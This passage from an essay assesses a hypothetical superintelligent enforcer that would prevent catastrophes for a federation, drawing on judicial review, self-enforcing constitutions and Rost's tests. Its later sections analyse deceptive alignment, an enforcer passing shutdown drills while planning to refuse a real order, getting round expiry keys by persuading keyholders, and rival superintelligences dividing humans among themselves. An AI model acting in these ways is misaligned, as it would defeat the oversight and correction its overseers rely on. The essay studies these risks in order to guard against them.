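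Dividing power in this way could make both kinds of error rarer. Suppose at least three of five independent guardians must agree before any can act. If each recognizes a real catastrophe 90 percent of the time, a majority will recognize it about 99 percent of the time. If each has a 1 percent chance per decade of turning against the people, the chance that at least three do so in the same decade is about one in 100,000. But as with Condorcet's voters, this works only if their errors are independent. Five copies of one system would share its flaws, and five systems trained in similar ways might have most of their flaws in common. Waiting for a third vote also takes time, which a last-moment enforcer may not have.

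Adding defenders makes people safer if they all guard the same point, but not if each guards a different point and a single breach is fatal. Letting every country run its own shield would be more like the second case. That was part of Yudkowsky's argument for a single Sysop, but he also wrote that if no one entity could be trusted with power, a benevolent AI would have to leave many independent civilizations in place.

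The active shield is also more like a backstop than it first appears. Peterson and colleagues say that it would create and maintain an effective monopoly of force. Citizens who wanted to resist it would face the combined strength of all its parts. Dispersion gives them valuable protection against the failure or capture of one part, but does not by itself enable them to overrule the whole.

Air filters, vaccines and better disease monitoring are more truly dispersed, because they protect people without giving anyone power over them. Bostrom recommends speeding up such protective technologies, but he does not expect them to be enough if attack keeps its advantage over defence. People also have to use them. According to Peterson and her co-authors, researchers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s, yet a multi-trillion-dollar industry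 grew up on insecure foundations and is very hard to move off them.

The better such defences work, the more trustworthy a superintelligent backstop must be to be worth the risk, because it has fewer catastrophes left to prevent. If the defences reduced p from 1 percent per decade to 0.2 percent, a backstop that prevented 90 percent of the remaining catastrophes would be worth having only if q were below 0.18 percent.

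## Whether protection weakens the capacity for self-government

The calculations so far have assumed that a backstop doesn't change how much danger people create. But people who know they are protected may take more risks, which offsets part of the protection. This is called risk compensation. Law & Liberty's *How Judicial Review Creates Incentives for Reckless Legislation* gives the example of car insurance, which leads people to drive more miles and more recklessly. On this view, judicial review insures voters and legislators against unconstitutional laws, so both may become less careful to avoid them.

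A federation with a backstop might grow careless in this way. Its citizens and politicians might also slowly forget how to govern. Carelessness is a response to incentives and could end soon after the protection did, but a lost skill may take a generation to rebuild. The constitutional scholar who did most to raise the objection worried about both problems.

### Thayer's warning

James Bradley Thayer (1831–1902) taught at Harvard Law School. *To Save Democracy from Juristocracy* (Moyn and Stern 2025) traces his concern to 1883, when he returned from England. England was about to nearly double its electorate, and its courts could not overturn Parliament's laws. That October, the United States Supreme Court struck down the Civil Rights Act of 1875. Like many liberals of his time, Thayer believed in what Moyn and Stern call educative democracy, the idea that a mass electorate would make mistakes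 but would learn from them better than any elite governing in its place.

Thayer's *John Marshall* (1901), a book on the chief justice who decided *Marbury v. Madison*, describes how legislators and voters responded as American courts set aside more and more laws. Legislators left constitutional questions to the judges and came to assume that they could do anything the constitution allowed, as if honesty and fair dealing were irrelevant. Voters cheerfully elected men whom they would not have trusted with an important private affair, and were glad when "these few wiser gentlemen on the bench" protected them from the results. Thayer thought that this easy resort to the courts tended to "dwarf the political capacity of the people".

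In the 1870s the Supreme Court upheld state laws regulating what grain warehouses and railways could charge, and federal laws making paper money legal tender. Thayer conceded that striking these laws down would have saved the country some trouble and harm, but he thought the political debates that followed had taught people so much that the harm was well worth bearing. This is plausible for warehouse charges, because the country survived any mistake and could correct it, but people can't learn from a mistake that drives them extinct. Thayer's argument therefore gives little reason to object to a backstop that stops only irreversible catastrophes, unless people come to rely on it for other things.

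In *Policy Distortion and Democratic Debilitation* (1995), the American constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet separated two of the harms that Thayer had described. The first is that legislators stop thinking about the constitution because they count on judges to do it. Thayer had imagined their attitude as "if we are wrong, they say, the courts will correct it". The second is that legislators take judges too seriously. Tushnet cites the political scientist Alec Stone's finding that French legislators gave up some of their policy goals to protect bills from the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws. A legislature can suffer from both harms at once. Tushnet concluded from Canadian experience that section 33, Canada's legislative override, had failed as a way to combine strong courts with vigorous politics.

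Tushnet's 1999 book *Taking the Constitution Away from the Courts* went further. According to Flemming's summary in *The Constitution Outside the Courts* (2000), Tushnet blamed "judicial overhang" for stunting legislators' capacities and thought they might do better if judges left the constitution to them. Flemming replied that Tushnet had not thought enough about what would make legislators more likely to do this well. Flemming would keep judicial enforcement for matters where the political process is systematically untrustworthy. That principle suits a narrow backstop, because the political process can't learn from a fatal mistake.

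### How a rescue can encourage recklessness

Thayer described a pattern of behaviour without showing that sensible people would fall into it. *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing* (Fox and Stephenson, 2011) presents a mathematical model in which sensible people sometimes do. The model has a leader, a judge and a voter. A normal policy is usually best, but occasionally an extraordinary one is better, such as price controls or an intrusive surveillance programme. A competent leader can tell which kind is best, while an incompetent one knows only the odds. The voter doesn't know whether the leader is competent.

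The leader first proposes a policy. If it is extraordinary, the judge looks at imperfect evidence about the situation and either upholds the policy or replaces it with the normal one. The voter sees the proposal and the ruling, but she votes before she can see whether the policy worked. The more competent the leader seems to her, the better his chance of re-election. All three want the right policy. The judge has no other goal, but the leader also wants to stay in office.

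In one of Fox and Stephenson's numerical examples, the normal policy is right 80 percent of the time, half of all leaders are competent, and leaders give re-election four times as much weight as policy. Suppose first that there is no judge. If incompetent leaders always chose the normal policy, as the voter would like, a leader who chose the bold policy would prove himself competent, while the voter would think a leader who chose the normal policy only 44 percent likely to be competent. Incompetent leaders therefore have a reason to choose the bold policy sometimes without knowing whether it is right, which Fox and Stephenson call posturing. The more often they posture, the weaker boldness becomes as evidence of competence, and in this example they posture about 12 percent of the time. The country gets the right policy 86.4 percent of the time.

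Adding a judge who follows evidence that is right 70 percent of the time changes the leader's incentives in two ways. Without her, an uninformed bold policy has a 20 percent chance of being right, against 80 percent for the normal policy. With the judge there to correct it, a bold proposal leads to the right policy 70 percent of the time, so the gap with the normal policy shrinks from 60 percentage points to 10. This bailout effect encourages posturing. But the voter also learns about the leader from the ruling. The voter puts the probability that the leader is competent at 71 percent if the judge upholds a bold policy, and at 39 percent if she strikes it down. Because judges overrule incompetent leaders more often, this legitimation effect usually discourages them from posturing.

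In the example the bailout effect is stronger. Incompetent leaders posture 15 percent of the time, and the share of right policies falls to 86.3 percent. The judge corrects many bad proposals, but she also blocks some good ones, and the extra posturing makes the net effect negative. The loss is tiny and does not come from bias or stupidity. A judge whose evidence was barely better than a coin toss would have deferred to the leader every time, and the country would have been slightly better off. Fox and Stephenson show that review can also do harm when the judge's evidence is good enough to outweigh the initial odds. Review is certain not to make policy worse only if the judge never makes mistakes.

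Review always improves policy if the judge sometimes blocks proposals and leaders posture less than they would without her. If they posture more, the result depends on whether she corrects more mistakes than she encourages. She is most likely to help when leaders are so ambitious that they would posture even without review, provided that competent leaders are neither very rare nor very common. Leaders who care mainly about good policy would not posture without review, so adding it can only make policy worse or leave it unchanged.

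In another example, leaders are more ambitious and only a fifth of them are competent. The judge trusts them so little that she blocks every bold proposal, which raises the share of right policies from 77 to 80 percent. But since no bold policy takes effect, incompetent leaders propose them as often as competent ones do. The voter can no longer tell the two apart, so she loses a way of choosing better leaders later.

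### What the record of courts can test

In *States Testing the Legal Limits*, Black and Shay (2021) studied every American state from 1971 to 2010 and found that states with more electoral competition were more likely to have a statute struck down by the Supreme Court. This fits the idea that politicians under pressure take constitutional risks. The finding does not show that the Court's protection encouraged them, because the Court could review every state's laws throughout the period.

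German evidence complicates the bailout effect. Schroeder examined German federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015 and reviewed by the Constitutional Court. The court was less inclined to strike down a law when lawmakers had dismissed credible advice that it was unconstitutional. Lawmakers who knowingly pass a constitutionally doubtful law may therefore be wrong to count on a court to strike it down. A superintelligence that kept to its mandate would presumably be more dependable, so lawmakers would be more tempted to take that risk.

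The timing of review offers a more direct test. In *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing*, Ward and Gabel changed the model so that a bad policy does some damage before the court can rule. If the court judges in the same way, leaders never posture more under later review than under earlier review, and they often posture less, because the court can no longer rescue them completely. Voters do not always gain, since very ambitious leaders may posture anyway and do damage that earlier review would have prevented.

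If this is right, courts that review laws before they take effect should strike them down more often. A standard model in which legislators care only about policy predicts either no difference or the opposite. *CompLaw* (Gabel, Carrubba and colleagues, 2024) presents a database designed to compare these predictions. It includes 13 years of rulings by the French Constitutional Council and rulings from some 40 countries in or near 2003. This comparison can distinguish between theories of how legislators think, but it is indirect evidence of recklessness, because the share of laws struck down also depends on the judges. It also cannot show whether politicians have lost any skill.

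### Posturing in the federation

Suppose that during a disease scare the federation's health minister wants to lift the limits on experiments with dangerous viruses. She doesn't know whether this is wise, but it would look decisive. If there were no backstop, the thought of killing everyone, herself included, would probably restrain her. She has less to lose when she can expect a backstop to stop a disaster.

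A leader might also threaten a rival with nuclear war, knowing that the backstop would block the launch. The rival would know this too, so the threat would be empty, but it might still impress voters. In Fox and Stephenson's model, even leaders who care a great deal about policy may posture if they are certain the judge will block whatever they propose.

The legitimation effect would be weak. On the earlier illustrative figures, the backstop would have to stop a catastrophe only about once every eleven centuries, so hardly any voter would ever see it happen. An intervention might also come long after the minister who caused it had left office. Fox and Stephenson note that review after the election still rescues the leader but comes too late to inform voters' choices. The federation could reduce this problem by requiring the backstop to report near misses and the decisions that led to them,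 so that voters could punish recklessness before the backstop had to intervene.

The charter's high threshold would help more, because the backstop would not step in for an ordinary epidemic. A minister who neglected laboratory safety could still cause a disaster for which voters would blame her. Smaller failures would discipline politicians as Ward and Gabel predict. It is harder to learn about nuclear war this way, because a general war may come without smaller ones first.

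### A ninefold margin

The earlier formula shows how much carelessness the federation could afford. In that example, a backstop that prevented 90 percent of catastrophes and added a danger of 0.1 percent cut the total risk per decade from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Let p′ be the danger that people create once they know they have protection. The backstop stops being worth having when

0.1 × p′ + 0.1% = 1%,

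which gives p′ = 9 percent. People would have to become nine times as dangerous before they cancelled the benefit. If they became twice as dangerous, the total risk would rise only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

A nine percent risk is reckless. A people that ran it without protection would have less than one chance in ten thousand of lasting a thousand years. Some of the increase might also be deliberate and sensible. The thirty proposals that are safe only with a backstop would all raise p′, and adopting them was one of the reasons for having a backstop. Similarly, a driver who goes faster because she has better brakes gives up some safety to arrive sooner.

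However, the margin depends heavily on the backstop's reliability. If it prevented only half of all catastrophes, the benefit would disappear at 1.8 percent, before people had become twice as dangerous. People might also not notice that they were becoming more dangerous. At 9 percent per decade, the backstop would stop a catastrophe about once every 120 years, so many people would never see one.

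We can learn little about political skill from the calculation, because it counts only catastrophes and the end of self-government. A federation whose voters chose their leaders thoughtlessly and whose ministries could barely function would still count as a success as long as it held elections. The calculation also keeps the danger from the backstop at 0.1 percent, although that danger may depend on how well people watch the backstop. If less capable citizens let it rise to 0.5 percent, the benefit would disappear once people became five times as dangerous. At 0.9 percent, there would be no room for people to become more dangerous. Fox and Stephenson's model cannot fill this gap, because it fixes each leader's competence at the start and so allows leaders to behave worse but not to lose skill.

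### What the federation would still practise

A defender of the backstop can answer that it leaves nearly all of politics alone. The federation can still wreck its currency, neglect its schools or lose a conventional war. Warehouse charges and paper money, the issues from which Thayer thought Americans had learned so much, would be outside the mandate. A court that reviews hundreds of laws on every subject gives politicians far more opportunities to stop thinking than the backstop would.

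This is a strong reply, but it assumes that the habit of relying on the backstop would stay within the three acts. Thayer's legislators left constitutional questions to judges and came to treat whatever was constitutional as acceptable. A minister in the federation might similarly defend a dangerous research programme by pointing out that the backstop had not objected, though this would show only that the programme was not about to end the world. Some skills, such as negotiating arms control, would also lose their main use, which would make the backstop even harder to retire.

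Another reply is that people learn very little from fear of extinction. They learn to govern through repeated attempts and mistakes they survive, and extinction allows neither. Fear may even make government worse. Fox and Stephenson expect posturing to be especially likely in an emergency, when voters want their leaders to do something, and they cite critics who see it in the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. People with less reason to panic might deliberate better. But governments can learn from near misses, as the American and Soviet governments did when they set up a direct line after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A backstop that quietly prevented such crises would also take away the chance to learn from them.

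To decide between these views, researchers would have to measure carelessness and skill separately. They could measure carelessness by comparing laboratory accidents, inspection spending and military near misses before and after the backstop began operating. To measure skill, they would have to look outside the backstop's mandate, for instance at how quickly governments repaired a failed pension scheme and whether voters removed the ministers responsible. If people became more careless about viruses but handled pensions as well as ever, the narrow mandate would have limited the damage. If they handled both worse, Thayer's fear would be much more serious.

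Even then the cause would be hard to establish. A backstop against extinction protects everyone at once, so there would be no unprotected population to compare with. Studying courts would be a better, though imperfect, way to find out in advance. Researchers could follow legislators in countries that introduced judicial review at different times, and compare them with legislators in a country without it, such as New Zealand. The most worrying result for the federation would be a decline in the quality of debate on subjects that judges never touch. The federation could also regularly have its officials handle a simulated plague without the backstop's help. If they did worse each time, the federation would have some warning before it needed the skill.

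## What keeps an enforcer within its mandate when it is stronger than the governed

However well the federation's officials kept up their skills, they would still depend on the backstop to confine itself to three acts, which so far has been an assumption. Human constitutions rest on a similar assumption, since presidents and generals could break most of the limits on them. Political scientists have explained fairly well why leaders often don't. But the explanations mostly depend on powerful people having something to lose, which might not be true of a superintelligence.

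### Who holds the ropes

Thomas Hobbes doubted that any law could bind a sovereign. He wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a ruler who can make and repeal laws can free himself from a troublesome one by repealing it, and that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". The smoker who promised only himself that he would stop could release himself from his promise in the same way.

Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, complained that constitutional lawyers had almost entirely ignored the question of what makes constitutional limits hold, as the ropes held Ulysses, because they were so busy asking whether limits on majorities are democratic. If a popular president and most voters think a war is vital to the country, someone has to explain why he would let a constitutional clause stop him.

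Levinson thinks the usual lawyers' answer, that the courts would stop a president who overstepped, leaves open why the president would obey them, since judges have no soldiers and need his cooperation to enforce their rulings. In 1801 the Federalist party, which had just lost power, tried to entrench itself in the American judiciary. The party of Jefferson, the new president, responded by repealing the law that had enlarged the courts, began impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into docility. Madison had already doubted written limits in general. He told Jefferson in 1788 that if a rebellion alarmed the people as well as the government, nothing on paper would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention.

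Levinson gathers several better explanations from the social sciences. Rival groups benefit from having a settled way to decide, just as drivers benefit from all keeping to one side of the road, and they may accept defeat because the alternative is civil war. A party that expects to be in opposition soon has a reason to protect the independent courts it will need then. People also invest in the arrangements they have. For example, parties adapt to the electoral system, and newly enfranchised voters don't vote to disenfranchise themselves. Habit also helps by making the alternatives hard to imagine.

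These forces are real, but they often fail. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years. If constitutions failed at a constant rate, only about one in 75 would last a century. The American constitution is a great exception, but a backstop would have to keep to its charter for much longer still to be worth the danger of launching it.

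A backstop would hold the federation to its promises about its own conduct, at least for the three acts, but somebody would then have to explain what keeps the backstop within its mandate. Levinson's concern is that judges are too weak to restrain a president. A superintelligence raises the opposite problem, because nobody would be strong enough to restrain it.

### A ruler and two groups

The best-known account of how people restrain a ruler is Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), which treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler may be able to defeat any one group but not all of them together, so he respects limits when he expects citizens to unite against him for breaking them. A constitution that holds for this reason is self-enforcing, meaning each powerful party does better by obeying it, given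 what the others would do.

A game with invented numbers, much simpler than Weingast's model, illustrates the idea. Farmers and merchants each hold 8 units. The ruler may take 3 from one group, say the farmers. A group that resists loses 1. If both groups resist, they succeed with probability s. When they succeed, the ruler loses office and the farmers get their 3 back. A group that resists alone always fails.

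Farmers who give in keep 5. If both groups resist, the farmers end up with 7 when they succeed and 4 when they fail, which averages 4 + 3s. That is more than 5 only if s exceeds one third. Losing office costs the ruler 6, so against united resistance he can expect

3(1 − s) − 6s = 3 − 9s,

and abuse pays only when s is below one third. (The two thresholds are equal only because of the numbers in this example.) If s is one half and both groups will resist, taking from the farmers costs the ruler 1.5 on average, so he leaves them alone.

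A harsher punishment for the ruler doesn't make up for a low chance that resistance succeeds. If he lost 60 by being removed from office, even a one in five chance of removal would deter him. But at those odds the farmers could expect only 4.6 from resisting, against 5 from giving in, so they would give in and the ruler would not be deterred.

The merchants have the least reason to resist. They have lost nothing, and resisting would leave them with 7 instead of 8 whether or not it succeeded. They would join only because they fear being next. Suppose a ruler who stays in office will later take 3 from the merchants with probability f. Resisting is then worthwhile for them only if 3fs is more than the 1 they would lose by it. When s is 80 percent, f must be above about 42 percent. The ruler can raise that threshold by giving the merchants 1 of the 3 he takes. Resisting would then lose them 2,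 so f must be above about 83 percent, and the ruler still keeps 2.

Even frightened merchants will stay at home if they expect the farmers to do so. To act together, both groups must recognize the same act as a breach, and each must know that the other does. Sonia Mittal and Weingast, quoted in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), argue that constitutions help citizens act together by defining what counts as a transgression. But Hadfield and Weingast hold in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) that ordinary people can coordinate their punishments only around rules with certain qualities, including clarity, openness and stability.

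The federation's charter would meet this standard in some cases. If the backstop dissolved a parliament, everyone would know it had broken the charter. But if it stopped engineers from releasing their self-replicating machines, some citizens would think it was doing its job and others that it had invented the danger. Someone must decide whether a trigger has occurred, and if only the backstop can tell, it sets the limits of its own mandate.

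Self-enforcing constitutions also protect the people whose resistance a ruler has reason to fear. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a constitution lasts partly because it lowers the stakes of politics for powerful groups. Their example is the Takings Clause, which restricts the American government's power to take private property, which at the time included slaves. Slaveholders got this guarantee because they could have wrecked the new union. The people they enslaved had a much smaller chance of resisting successfully and got nothing from the bargain.

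### When resistance cannot succeed

If a superintelligence controlled its own weapons and factories, s, the chance that united resistance succeeds, might be one in a thousand. The farmers would then give up 1 to resist, for an average gain of 0.003. An enforcer that took 3 could expect a net gain of 2.991, even if every citizen rose against it.

Suppose that citizens would resist anyway, on principle, and that the enforcer has an aversion to breaking its charter worth d in the same units. It stays within its mandate if d is greater than 3 − 9s. When s is 30 percent, an aversion of just over 0.3 is enough, because fear of losing office also restrains the enforcer. As s nears zero, the threshold for d rises to 3, and the enforcer's restraint depends wholly on its own aims.

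An enforcer can be tempted to exceed its mandate even if it isn't greedy. A superintelligence that cared only about preventing plagues could do the job the federation gave it more easily, and with better results, if it closed every virus laboratory in the world. A conscientious police chief would likewise solve more crimes if he could search every house, but he has to worry about judges, newspapers and his own officers.

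Human rulers also need helpers. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, examined why a leader fighting for power might accept a court of supporters who could bring him down. People will not risk their lives for a leader who can refuse to reward them once he has won. If his supporters can desert him together when he cheats one of them, his promises become believable, so he can recruit more supporters. A superintelligence with its own robots does not need to recruit anyone. It also has little reason to guard its reputation, because it can do without the federation's future cooperation.

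Levinson describes investment and habit as forces that entrench an institution. They would still operate if the enforcer were stronger than the governed, but they would entrench the enforcer, not the limits on it. Laboratories whose research is safe only under a backstop would lobby to keep it, and citizens born under it would have trouble imagining life without it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI's superhuman capacity for enforcement to both strengthen and undermine institutions that depend on the rule of law. A state that could enforce every rule perfectly would prevent lawbreaking, but also resistance to bad laws.

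The federation could try to hold s above zero by making the backstop depend on people, for example for electricity or spare parts. Striking technicians would then have real power over it, but so would an aggressor who captured the power station an hour before launching missiles. A superintelligence might also escape this dependence by finding another supplier or persuading the technicians. Dependence on people is probably worth having during the first years, when the makers are most likely to discover a fault, but it gives less protection as the system becomes more capable.

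### Rost's six tests

The game assumes that citizens can at least recognize a breach. Rost argues that this ability would also fail, because theories of good government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly equal minds, which he calls cognitive comparability. Nobody had to state this assumption before because every ruler has been human.

Rost's six tests come from political theory and AI safety research. Legitimacy requires a justification for the enforcer's power that meets a defensible standard, such as being acceptable to all reasonable citizens. Accountability requires the enforcer to explain itself to somebody who can penalize it. Corrigibility means that people can correct it or shut it down, and non-domination means that they also have effective means to contest what it does. Subsidiarity limits it to matters that lower levels of government cannot handle. Resilience requires that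 the rest of government keep working if it fails. Rost treats each test as necessary, so a proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate.

Bounded superintelligent authority fails four of them however it is designed. It fails on legitimacy because citizens cannot accept or reject a justification they cannot follow. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to inspect, from incomprehensible reasoning, which no human mind could follow even with full access. Better tools might remove opacity. A diligent reader can get through a judge's 200-page opinion, but no amount of diligence would help with a kind of reasoning that humans cannot do.

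It fails on non-domination because people cannot effectively contest an enforcer so much more capable than they are. Rost thinks both these failures call for new political theory. The failures on subsidiarity and resilience seem to him more like hard design problems. A single enforcer is a single point of failure, and its mandate will tend to grow.

Rost describes three ways in which a mandate grows, all of which could happen in the federation. Suppose an ordinary epidemic kills a million people while the backstop, as the charter requires, does nothing. Legislators who have watched it succeed elsewhere may vote, by proper democratic procedure, to add epidemics to its mandate, then famines, then financial crashes. The backstop might also act without permission during an epidemic and have a grateful public approve it afterwards. And some dangers have no clear limits, so an enforcer that sees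 how a trade dispute could lead to nuclear war might claim a say in trade. Rost's respective remedies are a charter that is hard to amend, rules for crises agreed in advance, and independent judges of where the mandate ends. The first remedy makes it harder to correct a mandate that was too wide from the start.

Rost divides accountability into transparency, which lets others see what the enforcer did and why, answerability, which obliges it to justify itself, and sanctions. In a central bank these safeguards are separate, so if one is weak the others can still work. Even if the bank's reasoning is obscure, legislators with staff economists can question its governor, check whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else.

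With a superintelligence, all three safeguards depend on whether the overseers can judge its work. If they can't, they cannot follow its published reasoning or tell a good answer from a plausible one, and they don't know when to impose a sanction or whether the enforcer could evade it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each safeguard catches 70 percent of abuses and they fail independently. Then 2.7 percent of abuses escape all three. If the overseers cannot judge the work in half of all cases, the safeguards fail together in those cases, and about 51 percent of abuses escape overall.

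Rost nevertheless classifies accountability as a contingent failure, which a better understanding of AI systems might repair, but concedes that this label may understate the problem. That concession seems more important than the label, because better tools would reduce opacity but would help people much less to judge the system's reasoning if its advantage lies in reasoning they cannot follow.

A critic could say that Rost built his conclusion into his tests, since he took them from theories about governing equals and applied them to an enforcer far stronger than anyone it governs. He answers that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks largely passing on accountability and the European Commission doing worse on non-domination. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but not that comprehension is always necessary. It may not be, because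 people can often check an answer they could not have found. If the backstop reported that a certain virus would kill everyone, human virologists could test its account of how the virus spreads without reproducing the whole analysis.

Checking works less well for the decisions that matter most. Rost suggests confining such a system to fields where people can assess its outcomes, but preventing extinction is among the hardest outcomes to assess, because success means that nothing happens. On the earlier illustrative figures, the backstop would act about once every eleven centuries, so it would never build up a record. After each intervention, people would have to rely on its account of what would have happened otherwise, and on the evidence it chose to show them.

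### Designing the enforcer's aims

A defender of the backstop can reply that the federation chooses what the enforcer wants, an advantage no constitution has ever had. A people can select its judges, but judges arrive with their own ambitions and loyalties. The makers of a superintelligence could in principle build it to care about its charter, which in the game means making d very large.

Relying on an official's conscience also has some precedent. In a reply to an article by Levinson, Chafetz argued that constitutions hold partly because people feel morally obliged to accept what their community has decided, a view he traced to Aristotle and the American framers. Seidman (2012), in *Parchment and Obligation*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Levinson's article. He thought that if interests and habits hold society together, people could drop the myth that they must obey commands written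 more than two centuries ago, and society would still hold together. If Seidman is right about human beings, a constitution can work without a sense of duty among them, but a superintelligent enforcer would still need one because it lacks the interests that would take the place of duty.

Developers already use written principles to shape the character of AI systems. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes one method, constitutional AI, in which they train a model to criticize and revise its own answers by those principles. Citizens can read and dispute the principles, unlike a judge's private convictions. But someone has to keep and revise them, and *Living constitutions* leaves open who that should be. This gap is very serious for a backstop, because whoever could rewrite the principles would control an enforcer that no one could resist. Even a machine that reliably obeyed its principles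 would be dangerous if the wrong people could rewrite them.

Training also differs from outside restraint. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for software that helps run buildings, notes that training shapes a model's disposition, while rules enforced during operation restrict what the model may do whatever its disposition. The agenda recommends both, arguing that no polity has ever relied on good character alone. Building managers can use both because they can switch off a misbehaving program. Once its enforcer could overcome any outside restraint, the federation could rely only on the enforcer's disposition.

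A polity that tried to bind a superintelligence would also have trouble knowing whether it had succeeded. The legal scholar David Law, in a 2005 draft called *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, distinguished effective commitments from persuasive ones. A superintelligence might be committed to its charter without anybody being able to tell, so rival states would still have reason to fear it. Or it might behave perfectly in every test because it knew it was being tested.

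AI safety researchers use the term deceptive alignment for when a model appears to share its makers' aims during evaluation but pursues different ones once it is in use. Research on current models only partly helps designers guard against this. Rost reports that methods for looking inside a model now work on deployed systems, but that they identify individual features without explaining decisions. He also cites research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger models.

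Such results are weak evidence about a backstop, because the supervisors can still partly judge the model's work, and Rost expects people to lose that ability when they face a superintelligence. But a method that fails on present models will probably also fail on a far more capable one, so designers can learn more from failures now than from successes.

### Accepting correction

If the makers cannot get all of the enforcer's aims right, they might concentrate on making it accept correction and shutdown. Such an enforcer would seem to meet Kis's control condition, since people could remove or overrule it. It would also change the game, because people could resist by voting instead of staging an uprising, and they would succeed almost every time.

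Rost sets out possible reasons why a superintelligence would not resist being shut down. It may value accepting correction, in which case its makers have already solved a large part of the alignment problem. Its architecture may make resistance impossible however clever it is, but nobody has shown how to build such an architecture at that level of capability. It may be too weak to resist, in which case it is not the superintelligence that the proposal requires. Rost adds that it might choose to accept correction because it concludes that it governs better when people trust it. This is conceivable, but Bodin's king reasoned the same way, and trust in him lasts only as long as he keeps reaching that conclusion.

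The main weakness is that accepting correction is itself one of the enforcer's aims, so in the game it raises s to nearly 1 only while the enforcer keeps that aim. A federation that relied on both a good disposition and a working off switch would be relying on the enforcer's aims in both cases, and a fault in training that damaged one safeguard could easily damage the other.

An enforcer that accepts correction may be a more realistic aim than a benevolent one. Its makers can specify that it stops when the federation's assembly votes to stop it without first settling what is good for humanity, and people can test whether it does. The federation could hold unannounced shutdown drills every few months. These would reveal ordinary faults, such as a robot that did not receive the order. They would be poor at detecting an enforcer that complied with every drill but intended to refuse a real order,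 since it could probably tell the two apart.

An enforcer that accepts shutdown also needs a rule for whose orders to accept. A state planning a nuclear attack would first try to have the backstop turned off, perhaps by bribing or threatening members of the assembly. If the backstop refused orders it thought came from bribery, it would be deciding for itself when to obey. If it accepted all properly issued orders, the attacker would need to corrupt only a majority. Requiring a large majority and a waiting period would make corruption harder, but would also keep a faulty backstop in force for longer.

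### Expiry dates

An expiry date can end the backstop's authority without anyone having to persuade it. Rost's specification requires regular reauthorization, and a charter could provide that the mandate lapses after ten years unless the federation renews it, just as a Roman dictator's powers ended after six months. The enforcer would then no longer benefit from delay, because a deadlock in the assembly would remove it rather than leave it in place, as happens under an ordinary charter.

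That is a real gain for a people that is divided or slow to notice a problem, but protection could also lapse by accident. If each renewal has a 5 percent chance of failing for reasons unconnected with the backstop, such as a quarrel over the budget, the chance that protection never lapses over a century of ten-year terms is only about 60 percent. Everyone would also know the date of each vote, so a state planning an attack would know when to prepare. Any group able to block renewal could demand favours in return for its support.

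Renewal could also become a formality. The federation's assembly would have to judge the backstop's work, which Rost doubts it could do, and in most decades there would be no work to judge. After five or six renewals, voting against another would look reckless, even to members who could no longer say why the backstop deserved their trust.

When a mandate expires, the enforcer loses its legal authority but not its power to act. An army can refuse to follow a dictator whose six months are up, but an enforcer that needs no army has to choose to stop. Engineers might build the expiry date into the machinery, for instance by making the system require a fresh cryptographic key every ten years. This would stop a machine that was merely following outdated instructions, but a superintelligence that wanted to continue would have ten years to find a way around the requirement or persuade a keyholder.

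### Enforcers that check one another

The remaining reply is that other superintelligences could perhaps restore the balance of power the game needs, even if no group of people can resist one. If five systems of roughly equal strength had the same charter, the rest could combine against any that breached it. Then s would be high again, and a system tempted to exceed its mandate would have something to lose. Rost analyses only a single enforcer, but suggests that any workable scheme would probably need something of this kind.

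This is the most promising reply, because it doesn't require any one system to be trustworthy. It also makes better use of the systems' capability than human oversight does, since they could follow one another's reasoning and explain to people where a rival's account was false. An assembly that could not judge a technical claim might still learn something from seeing four systems dispute it, as a jury learns from opposing experts.

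The arithmetic in favour of several guardians depended on their failing independently. The game shows a different problem, which arises even if they share no faults and every system works as its makers intended. The systems now take the places of the ruler and the two groups, and human beings are only something the players might divide. Suppose one system takes over a region that the charter leaves to its inhabitants. The others have lost nothing. They will resist if they care about the charter, but if they care mainly about their own security, they will resist only for fear of being next, and the offender can prevent that by giving them a share, as the ruler did with the merchants.

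The systems might find a stable peace among themselves, with limits that each had good reason to respect. This would be a self-enforcing constitution, but human resistance would play no part in upholding it. Like the enslaved people whom the Takings Clause treated as property, humans would be protected only if some party to the bargain happened to care about them. Mutual checks can therefore reduce the danger that one enforcer with bad aims will rule everyone, but at least some enforcers must still want to protect the people they act for.

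If deterrence failed, the federation would be caught in a war between superintelligences, which might cause the irreversible catastrophe that the charter was supposed to prevent. An enforcer that valued human survival might therefore tolerate a rival's small breaches of the charter rather than risk war over them. Each tolerated breach would make the next one harder to treat as a reason for war, and the rival could learn how much it could safely take.

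## The record of enforcers weaker and stronger than the people

Nobody has lived under a superintelligence, but the history of human enforcers offers some evidence on whether limits enable the people they bind, and on whether an enforcer becomes more dangerous when the people can no longer resist it. Parliaments and courts come first because they command no soldiers and have to get their way by other means.

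### English loans before and after 1688

In 1617 King James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and made his lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent, and repaid the lenders only in 1628. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use this history to explain why the Stuart kings could borrow so little. Nobody believes the promises of a king who can rewrite his own debts, which is the problem Holmes described.

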